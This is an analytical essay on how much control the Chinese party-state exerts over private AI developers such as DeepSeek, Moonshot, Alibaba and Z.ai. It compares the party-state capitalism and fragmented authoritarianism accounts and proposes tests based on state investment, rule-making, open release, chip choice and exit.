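# How much control the Chinese party-state really exerts over its AI developers

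## The companies, the state bodies and what "control" means

China's most capable AI models come mostly from private companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These are AI developers, meaning companies or laboratories that train large general-purpose models. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs, has wide powers over them, as it does over every business in the country. Its relations with the developers matter abroad because their models are good. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in July 2026 that the models were months rather than years behind the best American systems, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* (2026).

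Observers disagree about how to describe this arrangement. Some regard the companies as instruments of the party-state. Others see largely autonomous firms that bargain with a divided bureaucracy, and still others think state control tightens and loosens as political conditions change. Scholars have often described a state-controlled approach to innovation, while Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, prefers "managed pluralism". The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because people use "control" to mean different things and because the companies' behaviour fits several accounts equally well.

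### The developers

Alibaba and ByteDance are the giants among the developers. Jack Ma and a group of partners founded Alibaba in 1999, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It makes the Qwen models but earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing. ByteDance, which Zhang Yiming co-founded in 2012, is still privately held and earns most of its money from advertising on video apps such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Both companies have large businesses outside AI that can pay for AI research but that a displeased regulator could hurt.

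Liang Wenfeng, who made his money in a quantitative hedge fund, founded the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. He held nearly 90 percent of it before its first outside funding round in 2026 and kept control afterwards, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. DeepSeek has not made sales a priority, and some of the new investors have pressed it to find more ways of charging users.

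Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026). Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and usage, rose from $300 million in June 2026 to about $1 billion by the autumn, according to the newspaper's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

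Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and sells to businesses and government clients. Its rival MiniMax, founded in 2022, targets consumers, mainly outside China. Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* describes their stock-market debuts in Hong Kong, a day apart, in January 2026. Z.ai's income has since shifted from installing models on customers' own servers to metered access over the internet. In 2025 installations brought in 533.9 million yuan and metered access only 190.4 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. In the first half of 2026 metered access brought in 825 million yuan, 86.5 percent of the total, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). If the new buyers are numerous and small, losing any one government customer would hurt Z.ai less.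 But it still lost about 2 billion yuan in those six months, so it needs investors, and therefore the goodwill of whoever can block a share sale.

China also has public laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. But *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research organisation RAND, attributes most of the sector's growth to innovation at private firms, with help from the state.

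### The state bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and of AI services open to the public. It is a party office as well as a government one. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, also leads security reviews of foreign investment.

Two other ministries promote AI development more than they restrict it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes technical standards and plans. Its June 2026 guidelines set 17 tasks for integrating AI with the communications sector, with goals to 2030, as Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reports. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy and, with MOFCOM, writes the export catalogue, the official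 list of technologies that need an export licence or may not be exported at all. The main security organs are the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

The provinces and cities rank below all of these. They run laboratories and pilot zones and compete for promising firms. In a 2019 experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, Chinese firms looking for investors were on average put off by those with government ties, especially ties to the central government. Among local governments, only provincial ones put firms off significantly. CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, which describes the experiment, suggests that firms expect local officials to care more about business and less about politics. The experiment predates the present AI boom, but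 it is direct evidence that companies do not welcome every kind of government tie.

### The standing levers

The fullest list of the ways officials can influence a private company comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress and has a professional interest in the danger of such influence. USCC's *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021) holds that the authorities can compel any firm to act for them, whoever owns it.

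A firm with three or more party members must set up a party committee, whose work can include overseeing appointments and management decisions, running political education and monitoring staff. The committee's influence varies among private companies. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly 90 percent of state-owned enterprises rewrote their charters to raise the committee's standing, as did almost 6 percent of private firms, which were not required to.

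"Golden shares" are tiny state holdings with special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed internet fund paid $308,770 for 1 percent of a ByteDance operating unit in China, and an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) joined that unit's board. State investment funds operate on a larger scale. A government sponsor typically puts up 20 to 30 percent of a fund's target size and raises the rest from others. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. It was the only outside investor to keep voting rights in DeepSeek's first round, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

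Officials can refuse developers a licence or approval. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must satisfy rules on training data, personal information, content and security, and testing delayed some early launches. Procurement and compute subsidies are less coercive. City governments buy AI services, and vouchers cover part of a firm's bill for computing power, though RAND finds the allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient.

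The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and data-security law gives regulators grounds to visit companies. In September 2026 CAC officials reportedly went to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question senior executives. The American developer Anthropic had alleged that both companies routed users' conversations through its Claude models, and Beijing feared a leak of military and police information, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026).

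Finally, the party-state puts personal pressure on founders. Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks, officials summoned him and halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he founded. He then dropped out of public view for almost three months. The party's discipline inspectors, who according to USCC operate outside ordinary legal procedure, have also investigated prominent private firms.

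### Three distinctions

That list establishes *power in reserve*, the state's ability to overrule a firm whether or not it is doing so. Few serious observers deny that this power exists. The list does not establish how much the state uses it, and even USCC is cautious on that point, granting that the government's ability to direct firms often exceeds its knowledge of what they are doing. Ownership figures can be misread in the same way. CSIS reports work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues showing that 78 percent of the 1,000 largest private owners in China had direct or indirect business ties to the state, mostly through joint ventures, but adds that an indirect tie of this kind does not amount to direct control.

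Each new legal power raises the question of how much control the state will gain in practice. After MOFCOM proposed in October 2026 to add AI technologies to the export catalogue, Colville asked in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether the change would bring extra paperwork or a new means of control over open-source AI. Nobody can tell which from the wording of a rule. A record of licences granted, delayed and refused would be much better evidence.

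The second distinction is between a veto and positive direction. An official with a veto can stop a product launch, a listing or an export while knowing little about the technology. Positive direction means getting a firm to make something it would not otherwise have made, and to make it well. That takes knowledge of the technology, and money is a poor substitute. China's national semiconductor fund, launched in 2014, aimed to put $21 billion into closing the gap with the world's leading chip factories. According to USCC in 2021, the fund had failed to close that gap, although it had helped with chip design and packaging. A state might therefore be able to block a model's release without being able to get a firm to build a better one.

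Controlling what models say is different from controlling what firms build, release and buy. Control of speech is well documented. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules on synthetic voices and faces in early 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels. A Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is evidence of censorship, but it reveals almost nothing about who chose the model's size and training chips or decided whether outsiders could download it. Tight control of speech therefore does not show that the state tightly controls those decisions, and a firm that makes them freely may still have to censor its chatbot.

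### The inference problem

Even with clear definitions, control is hard to identify, because a firm that does what officials want may be following an order, anticipating their wishes, or doing what it already wanted to do.

AI developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay private. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, despite the expense of making it.

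Officials may have told the company to release its models openly. The party-state promotes open models, and RAND lists this among the policies that affect the makers of large models. An instruction would probably have come as window guidance, the informal and usually unpublished directions that Chinese officials give to companies, so the lack of a published order would prove little.

Or perhaps nobody had to ask. Moonshot's managers could see that open models were in favour. The company also wanted a Hong Kong listing, which required regulators' approval, so it had reason enough to stay on good terms with Beijing. Doing what one expects officials to want before they order it is called *anticipatory compliance*, and outsiders cannot tell it from free choice.

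Then there is the commercial explanation, which needs no officials at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese companies following close behind the leaders won trust by publishing their weights and designs. They gave up revenue and got worldwide adoption and a recognised name. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in Beijing can run an open model on its own machines. For Moonshot the bargain seems to have paid, since its recurring revenue roughly tripled in the months around K3's release and it entered talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from hosting the model. (K3 was also simply a strong model, so openness cannot take all the credit.)

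All three explanations predict the release, which is why the release cannot choose between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exactly. For two rival accounts, "officials decide" and "the firm decides":

odds after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if officials decide ÷ probability of the event if the firm decides)

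Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is 90 percent likely whether officials or the firm decides. Dividing one probability by the other gives 1, so the release shouldn't change an observer's view of who decides, and neither should a hundred more like it. Now suppose that publication would ruin a profitable business and that officials want it anyway. Release might still be 90 percent likely if officials decide, but only 20 percent likely if the firm does. If the release goes ahead, the odds that officials decide are multiplied by 4.5.

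So the informative cases are those where a firm's interests clash with the state's over something leaders care about. If a company gets its way on a matter senior officials do not care about, that is no evidence that it could have defied them.

Even these cases are limited evidence, for two reasons. First, a clash can show whether a firm yields to the state or does as it likes, but not whether a firm that complied was following an order or anticipating what officials wanted. Telling those apart takes other evidence, such as an official visit or the pattern across companies. Firms under a common order should move together, while firms guessing from vague signals should guess differently and sometimes wrongly. Second, firms that are good at anticipation avoid clashes, so the disputes that reach the newspapers over-represent cases in which someone misjudged what officials would tolerate or thought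 they could win.

### Five tests

Five questions set the interests of firms and officials against each other often enough to be useful.

1. Does state money buy a say? Founders want capital without interference, and a public investor may want influence for its money.
2. Who shapes the rules? Chinese regulators often publish drafts before final texts, so it is sometimes possible to see what changed and whose objections the change met.
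3. Who decides on open release? Developers have built their foreign following on free publication, and the proposed export catalogue would require licences for some advanced models.
4. Can the state impose a costly choice of chips? Developers prize Nvidia's processors, while Beijing wants them to use Chinese ones. In mid-2025 RAND put the number of models trained on Huawei hardware at fewer than ten.
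5. Can people, firms and capital leave? Moonshot had to unwind its offshore holding structure and move its legal home to China before it could file for its Hong Kong listing.

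## The case that control is tight

Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021) that China's economy no longer fits the long-standing label "state capitalist", which covers both its lively private businesses and the state that guides them. Under what they call party-state capitalism, the Communist Party puts its political survival before economic development. The state still owns companies and intervenes in markets, but the party also disciplines private capital and expects Chinese entrepreneurs and foreign companies in China to follow its line.

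A government that mainly wants to stay in power has reason to watch a profitable private company closely, because a rich firm with hundreds of millions of users could become a rival source of influence. Commercial success may therefore even bring a firm trouble, and it protects the firm less than it would under ordinary state capitalism, where a government that mainly wants growth has good reason to leave profitable companies alone.

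### Why the party tightened its grip

Pearson and her co-authors attribute the change only partly to Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012. In *The State and Capitalism in China* (2023), they describe a series of reactions to perceived threats, some of which came before Xi. Their 2022 paper, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, dates the start to the end of the 2000s, when leaders doubted their economic model and the global financial crisis had alarmed them. They accept that under Xi the party's methods became much more coercive and often reflected his own preferences.

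The economist Barry Naughton supports the early date with budget figures in a chapter of Kennedy and Blanchette's *Chinese State Capitalism* (2021). In the 1990s, planners lacked the information, tools and money to carry out many of their plans. Government revenue then rose from 10.2 percent of GDP in 1995 to 16.9 percent in 2005, so planners could afford to be ambitious again. In December 2006, the head of the agency that oversees state-owned companies named seven sectors, including oil, electricity and telecommunications, in which the state would keep absolute control. Xi inherited a state that already had the means and the wish to steer the economy. If that is right, tight control probably won't end when he leaves office.

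Pearson and her co-authors call China's economy "securitized", meaning that political control over firms and the management of risk take priority over rapid growth. The party exerts control from inside companies by changing how they govern themselves and investing in them through state-led financial vehicles, and from outside by setting political "red lines" that businesspeople must not cross. A developer with no state shareholder and an inactive party committee escapes most of the internal pressure but must still stay within the red lines.

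Foreign governments then restricted Chinese firms because they saw them, "sometimes accurately" in the words of Pearson and colleagues, as part of China's security resources. A company that loses foreign customers or suppliers has fewer alternatives to Beijing's support, so restrictions based on an assumption of tight control may help create that control.

People who cite the thesis often forget that it applies mainly to large companies in strategic sectors, such as technology and communications, and to firms whose products have both military and civilian uses. Smaller businesses and much of manufacturing "remain meaningfully privatized", according to Pearson and colleagues. An AI laboratory could therefore start out under light control and come under tighter control as soon as its model attracts wide attention.

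### A party that doesn't need shares

Jude Blanchette calls the system "CCP Inc.", replacing the country in the older phrase "China Inc." with the party. In his introduction to the volume he edited with Scott Kennedy, he argues that the party kept final political authority during the reform decades but left economic regulation to the government, and that under Xi the party itself moved to the centre of economic decisions. USCC points out that the law sets out how government agencies may intervene in a company but does not constrain the party in the same way, so outsiders may find it impossible to tell how much influence the party is using.

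The size of the state's stake in a company is also a poor guide to its control. Chinese law gives the state, as a shareholder, what the law professors Li-Wen Lin and Curtis Milhaupt call "super-control rights". The state can propose directors and senior managers, or propose their removal, with a stake of any size, while a private shareholder needs at least 3 percent of a company to nominate a director. The state also has a practical veto over asset transfers that could affect its interests. If these rights extend to stakes that the state holds through investment funds, the National AI fund's holding in DeepSeek could give the state more control than its size suggests.

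Companies have themselves helped blur the line between private and state ownership. According to the USCC, many private firms welcome state-owned shareholders in the hope of kinder treatment from regulators, and others have formed joint ventures with local state companies to enter regional markets. These ties show that firms adapt to state power, though a firm that sells a stake to win favours is also using the state for its own ends.

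According to USCC, managers of state-owned enterprises often build layers of subsidiaries to escape government oversight, which is at odds with the general theme of its account. If the state's own managers can hide things from it, a private laboratory whose work few officials understand probably can too.

### The argument applied to AI

Adam Bartley (2025), a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *China's AI Development Trajectory*. He challenges fragmented authoritarianism, the thesis that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries, localities and outside interests. In his account, that arrangement worked while Chinese developers could get what they needed from abroad. Then the United States restricted advanced chips, and neither industry nor local subsidies could replace them. China had aimed to make 70 percent of its own semiconductors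 by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the figure at about 30 percent. Beijing came to treat AI as a security matter and, from 2022, imposed more central coordination. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

Bartley's conclusion is milder than his title. He favours a "hybrid model", in which the centre takes charge of strategic technologies while looser arrangements survive elsewhere, and he rejects the picture of China as a single coordinated actor. Even so, his evidence is thin in places. Xi's complaint suggests that local governments were still duplicating one another's projects three years after the centre supposedly took over. One of the two documents that Bartley presents as products of the 2022 shift is a data-centre plan from July 2021, before the shift. Nearly all his examples concern provinces and cities, and although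 he says that pressure on private firms has grown, he doesn't describe a firm that gave way. He explains well why Beijing would want tighter control over AI developers, but he gives much less evidence that it has achieved this.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) write in *Regulatory Markets* that party organisations inside AI firms give the party-state "direct visibility" into the firms' operations and technology, and perhaps a growing say in them. The evidence for this needs close scrutiny because Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and has accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The article offers little evidence. The claim takes up part of one paragraph in a long article about another subject, and it rests on two general works about Chinese regulation and corporate governance. A party secretary who is also a senior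 engineer would plausibly know a good deal about a training run, but one who works in human resources might learn very little, even after attending many meetings.

The developers' products provide firmer evidence. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the party has built its control of information into Chinese models, and that Beijing is systematically promoting those models abroad. Wang cites tests in which leading models responded to questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi by refusing, evading or repeating official positions. The China Media Project, a research group, found that some foreign companies tried to remove pro-party bias from a DeepSeek model and failed. It also found that a Ugandan chatbot adapted from Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

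All of this is evidence of control over speech, not over the companies' other decisions. The Ugandan result is odd because Beijing had no obvious need to order Alibaba to protect Uganda's government. A model trained to be careful about one government may become careful about others, so even a politically convenient answer may not result from an instruction. Wang herself says that low cost is part of the models' appeal abroad.

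### Obedience without orders

None of these writers shows officials directing a laboratory's work from day to day. The best case for tight control doesn't need them to. It goes like this:

1. The party-state can ruin any AI developer or its founder, and no court would stop it.
2. The people who run the developers know this.
3. They can usually tell what the party wants on the matters it cares about.
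4. People who face ruin for defiance, and who know what counts as defiance, will comply without an order.
5. Therefore, on the matters the party cares about, developers do what it wants whether or not anyone tells them to.

Few people dispute the first premise, and Jack Ma's treatment taught every founder in China the second. The fourth is stronger than it looks, because fear works even when punishment is unlikely. A manager who weighs only money would comply when

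(chance of ruin after defying − chance of ruin after complying) × value at stake > gain from defying

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $50 billion and could earn an extra $500 million by defying officials. If defiance adds just over a 1 percent risk of ruin, the expected loss exceeds the gain. The party could therefore control a whole industry while punishing hardly anyone, so the fact that punishment is rare is not evidence that firms are free.

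The same calculation shows that the third premise is the weak one. The manager responds to the difference between the two risks. If officials are equally likely to ruin the company whatever it does, fear gives the manager no reason to choose one course over another. Fear affects a firm's choices only if its managers can tell what officials want. That can be hard even for someone as experienced as Ma, who had run a large Chinese company for two decades when he gave the speech.

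Vague red lines can deter firms effectively, because a firm that doesn't know exactly where a line is will stay well away from it and may give up things that officials would have allowed. But fear of crossing a line doesn't help a developer work out which research would produce a better model, so the argument better supports the claim that the state tightly controls what firms avoid than that it tightly controls what they make.

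Beijing wants capable AI companies, so a manager might reasonably doubt a threat to destroy a leading one. Officials can instead threaten smaller punishments, such as blocking a share sale or going after one executive. Those threats are more believable, but they deter less because the company has less to lose.

### Could anything refute it?

Blanchette asks why, if every Chinese company is a mere appendage of the party, Beijing needed fines and new rules to discipline technology firms in the crackdown that began in 2020. But he also points out how quickly whole sectors gave way, which suggests that the party's power over them was enormous.

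The claim that control is tight gains no support from any outcome if it is made to fit all of them. A determined believer can call it control when a firm obeys an order, fear when it behaves well without one, and permission from the party when it defies officials and survives. But someone who reads defiance as permission can't then point to obedience as evidence of control.

Proponents of this view can reasonably reply that fear can constrain a firm even if officials never act against it, and that its effects should show when circumstances change. After officials punish one founder, other founders whom they never contacted should become more cautious. When leaders publicly change their minds, firms should adjust before any rule appears. Companies with most of their business in China should yield sooner than companies that earn their money abroad. And if Pearson and colleagues are right about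 which firms the party cares about, control over a developer should tighten as the developer becomes important. This version of the thesis is testable because any of these predictions could prove wrong.

Secrecy is a weaker defence of the claim that control is tight. The party's informal methods explain why documents are scarce, but that scarcity is not evidence of tight control.

The reply also depends on deciding in advance what the party cares about. If observers decide that a matter was trivial only after seeing a firm get its way, the claim again becomes impossible to refute. Leaders' speeches, published plans and the rank of the officials involved provide independent evidence of the party's priorities. Given that evidence, the strongest case against the claim would be a leading developer that openly and repeatedly defied a clear demand from the top leadership without consequences.

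### What tight control predicts

For AI developers, the thesis implies fairly definite answers to the five test questions. The questions about chips and exit are the most demanding, because a company can lose a great deal by obeying on those issues.

| Question | What one should find if control is tight | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does state money buy a say? | Even a small public stake brings influence over appointments or strategy, and founders accept the money when they would rather not. | Founders turn state investors away, or take their money and ignore them, without suffering for it. |
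| Who shapes the rules? | Firms win changes on cost and detail, but leaders keep whatever they regard as a security matter. Firms adjust to drafts before they become law. | Firms openly oppose a security requirement that senior leaders want, and regulators drop it. |
| Who decides on open release? | Developers publish weights while Beijing favours openness and stop when it signals a change, even if publishing still pays. | A developer publishes an advanced model against clear official wishes and carries on as before. |
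| Can the state impose a costly choice of chips? | Developers move to Chinese chips when Beijing insists, and accept higher costs or weaker models. | Leading developers keep buying Nvidia's chips after a clear instruction to stop, and officials let them. |
| Can people, firms and capital leave? | Officials stop or reverse departures that matter to them, and others give up trying. | A leading developer moves abroad over Beijing's open objections and keeps its business in China. |

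## The case that the state is divided and firms have room

*Policy making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) is the founding text of the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which holds that most Chinese policy comes out of bargaining among officials. Managers find it harder to tell what officials want when those officials disagree.

Both words in the theory's name matter. Western scholars widely agree, as Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard observes, that a strong party-state holds the system together and that other forces pull it apart. The theory implies that the party's leaders personally decide only a small share of what affects a company, and that agencies with different jobs and interests settle the rest. It doesn't imply that a company could overrule the leaders.

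### How the bargaining works

The Chinese state ranks organisations as well as people. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. If MOFCOM wants something from the NDRC, or from Alibaba's home province of Zhejiang, it must persuade them or take the dispute to a shared superior. Superiors have little time, so most proposals go forward only when the agencies concerned agree. Susan Shirk, another political scientist, calls this "delegation by consensus".

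Leaders also need agreement from below. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) explains that lower bodies hold resources a policy needs, so negotiation continues after leaders announce it, and participants regard changes along the way as normal. A city that dislikes part of a national plan can apply that part slowly or ask for money first.

New policy is hard to pass when several agencies must consent to it. Seven government bodies jointly issued China's 2023 rules on generative AI. If all seven had to agree to a text, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, it would pass only about 48% of the time. In practice, agencies improve those odds by trading concessions, and a firm with an ally in one agency can try to get that agency to seek a concession on its behalf.

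Division among state agencies helps a firm that wants to carry on as it is, because any one of them may hold up a new restriction. But it can hurt a firm that needs several agencies to approve something new, such as a developer waiting for permission to sell shares abroad.

### How outsiders joined in

The 1988 theory was about officials. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that outsiders had since entered the bargaining by learning its rules. He studied "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time, money or reputation into getting a policy they favour. In China these included journalists, campaigners and officials with only a marginal role in the policy at issue. His main evidence came from about 80 interviews on dam projects in the south-west.

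In August 2003 the NDRC took two days to approve a plan to dam the Nu River, where a state-owned power company hoped to build 13 hydropower stations. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environmental agency who opposed the scheme, asked a Beijing campaigner for help. Scholars, charities and newspapers took up the cause, and in February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project. At Dujiangyan, opponents presented another dam as a threat to a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. That gave the Ministry of Culture a legitimate reason to intervene, and the Sichuan government cancelled the dam.

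A third dispute, at Pubugou, ended badly for the opponents. Between 50,000 and 100,000 residents occupied the site over compensation. The authorities imposed a news blackout, sent in the police and began construction a year late. Mertha attributes the difference in outcome to how well opponents framed their cause, though the successful ones also had the support of an official agency and avoided open confrontation.

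Huang Fajing, a maker of cigarette lighters in Wenzhou, is a closer parallel to an AI founder because he was protecting his business. In 1994, an American child-safety rule had cut Wenzhou's lighter exports by 70 percent in a month, and in 2001 Huang learned that the European Union was planning a similar rule. Officials told him that lighters had no strategic importance. He then paid for a conference, invited 17 factory owners and the press, and gave it a title that recalled old boycotts of Japanese goods. Mertha reports that this tiny industry got its concern onto China's trade agenda. Mertha chose the case because one would expect outsiders to have little influence on foreign trade.

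It is better evidence of access than of power. Huang got a hearing on an issue officials had dismissed as trivial, so he never had to defeat anyone senior who cared about the result. The Nu River campaigners faced powerful opponents, but they won because the premier took their side.

### The state as investor, regulator and customer

Law scholars Cheng and Lim make a similar argument about AI in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper. They examine the state's roles as investor, regulator and customer, using company charters, procurement contracts, policy documents, press reports, case studies and a few interviews. They conclude that the state works with private AI companies more through influence and incentives than through command.

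The paper covers the state's role as an investor with ownership figures for the 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019. In December 2024 the state held an average of 6.17 percent of each company, and ten of the 15 had no state equity. Without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, in which the state held 41.6 percent, the average is about 3.6 percent.

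These figures probably understate the state's presence, because they cover only each group's parent company or main operating business. They count Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as zero, though Cheng and Lim note that a fund under the CAC holds small stakes in Alibaba and Tencent subsidiaries. The paper's text also says that the state owns shares in three of the companies, while its table shows five, and it wrongly calls Hikvision majority state-owned.

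The paper is more useful on what a minority stake gives a state shareholder. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Mobile agreed to take 15 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, a holding that later fell to about 12 percent. The subsidiary got a seat on the board, another on the supervisory board and a nominee on a new committee for long-term strategy. In return, it promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At the insurer Ping An, the party secretary of a state shareholder sits on the strategy committee, and the company says it adopted all the committee members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim treat this as a sign of the committee's influence, but it could equally mean that members suggested only what the managers already wanted.

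Local governments rely heavily on financial incentives to regulate the industry. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and for training AI models. Guizhou, a cool province with plenty of hydropower, drew Tencent and Alibaba Cloud to its data-centre park with cheap electricity and land. Shandong subsidises suppliers of robot parts.

Some local governments are also lenient with companies they want to attract. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run commercial driverless taxis, although China had no national law on liability for accidents, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and got national approval only in 2023. Both firms moved ahead of the central government, but their cases are weak evidence about chatbots. A city can open its streets and airspace to taxis and drones, whereas a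 public chatbot comes under the CAC wherever its developer is based.

Companies lobby nationally as well. Robin Li of Baidu used his seat on a national advisory body to call for rules that would favour self-driving cars, and Tencent's Pony Ma submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Cheng and Lim document this lobbying but offer little evidence of what officials would have done without it.

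Cheng and Lim challenge a popular theory that police contracts help Chinese AI firms by giving them surveillance data. A contract between a railway police bureau and Yitu, a facial-recognition company, required Yitu to hand over its custom source code without keeping a copy, and to return and delete all data. Under a contract for government cloud services in Sichuan, Huawei must pay 30 percent of the contract's value if it breaches its data-security duties. Cheng and Lim suggest that firms file more patents after winning such contracts because the contracts bring money and demanding specifications. They concede that officials might still share data informally. Two contracts are also too few to establish how common these terms are.

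If they are right, developers depend on the state for one less thing. DeepSeek, for instance, trains its models on public web data and public datasets. However, the contracts describe a customer that dictates terms, which can be bad for a supplier's business. Revenue at the facial-recognition company SenseTime fell by 10.6 percent in 2023, partly because public bodies hadn't paid their bills.

Cheng and Lim say that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence, and that they did not set out to measure outcomes. Their choice of companies is an equally serious limit for this question, because the 15 include an insurer and a tutoring company but not DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot or Z.ai. Low state ownership also does little to decide between the two views, since under the party-state capitalism thesis the state can dominate a firm without owning much of it.

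### Who sets the guardrails?

Companies may also help set the limits on what AI products do. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* reported in 2026 that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help shape those limits through self-regulation and commercial strategy. The underlying study, *State, society, and market*, appeared in a peer-reviewed law journal in September 2025. In it, Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who work at British universities, sorted laws, technical standards and company policies on child protection and content regulation by who made them and which social norms they served.

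In 2021 ByteDance put verified users under 14 on its video app Douyin into a "youth mode", which limits them to 40 minutes a day and blocks access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou helped draft a 2022 standard on AI applications for children. Baidu's chatbot agreement bans content that damages international relations, and Chen and Xu found no obvious legal source for that ban. DeepSeek's terms of use forbid "vulgar" content.

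The DeepSeek example is weak. Chinese regulations already treated vulgarity as undesirable, so the company may have copied an official category into its terms. ByteDance designed its own limits, but only after a 2020 revision of the law on minors gave technology companies duties to prevent internet addiction. Chen herself says in Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds* (2026) that companies regulate themselves this way both to avoid trouble with the censors and to avoid losing angry parents as customers. The first motive is anticipatory compliance and the second is ordinary business, and we can't tell from the youth mode which mattered more.

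Baidu's clause seems to go beyond any written rule. The company may have been guessing at what officials would like, which would also be anticipatory compliance.

Chen and Xu chose fields in which companies visibly take part, and they left politically sensitive subjects for separate study. They also write that China has little faith in self-regulation by business. Their work offers good evidence that companies write some of the detail, and that parents' worries explain some rules better than the regime's fears do. It doesn't show a company prevailing over officials who disagreed with it, and Chen accepts that the power of actors outside the state needs further research.

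### Where firms get their leverage

Liang Wenfeng controls the votes at DeepSeek, even though the National AI fund has voting rights, so he can reject an investor's advice and the other shareholders cannot remove him. Officials who dislike his decisions would have to go through a regulator or pressure him personally, which takes more effort than a boardroom vote and may need senior backing. But concentrated control also means officials need to frighten only one person, as Jack Ma's case showed.

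Competition among cities also helps firms. Cheng and Lim explain that superiors judge local officials on growth and technological progress as well as obedience, and central designations such as "AI pilot zone" go to places that already look impressive. A well-known laboratory can therefore greatly help a local leader's career. Suppose Hangzhou would pay up to 300 million yuan to keep a laboratory that is worth 200 million to Shenzhen. The laboratory can hold out for at least 200 million, whereas it might have to settle for very little if only one city wanted it. Firms can use this leverage to get money, land, electricity and local permits, but not export licences or approval for a share sale in Hong Kong, which mayors have no power to grant.

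Firms also have technical knowledge that officials lack. Few officials can check a developer's claim that a proposed safety test would cripple its model, for example. Cheng and Lim list limited technical capacity among the reasons local officials relax or postpone enforcement. Companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud also sit on committees that write national AI standards.

Officials' lack of technical knowledge matters less when the result is easy to measure. A district government in Shanghai asked bidders for servers that could compare 160 faces per second and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99 percent accuracy, and nobody in the district office had to know how to build them. Similarly, an official who knows nothing about training a model can still count the Nvidia chips in a data centre.

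### When the top leadership takes an interest

Critics reply that this bargaining concerns routine business and stops once the top leaders care about the outcome. Xi has promoted "top-level design", in which the party centre plans a reform as a whole. He made merging military and civilian industry a national strategy, and in 2017 he became chair of a new commission to run it. His predecessor had not managed to create even a coordinating body. In his own article, Mertha expected little deviation from the official line on Taiwan or Tibet, which supports the critics' objection.

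The Japan Forum on International Relations used that military-civil policy to test whether the old theory still held, and in early 2021 it found no clear answer. Xi's commission was a real change, but the NDRC, the armed forces and the agency that oversees state-owned companies still appeared to have different goals, and nobody had settled how to fit local schemes into the national one.

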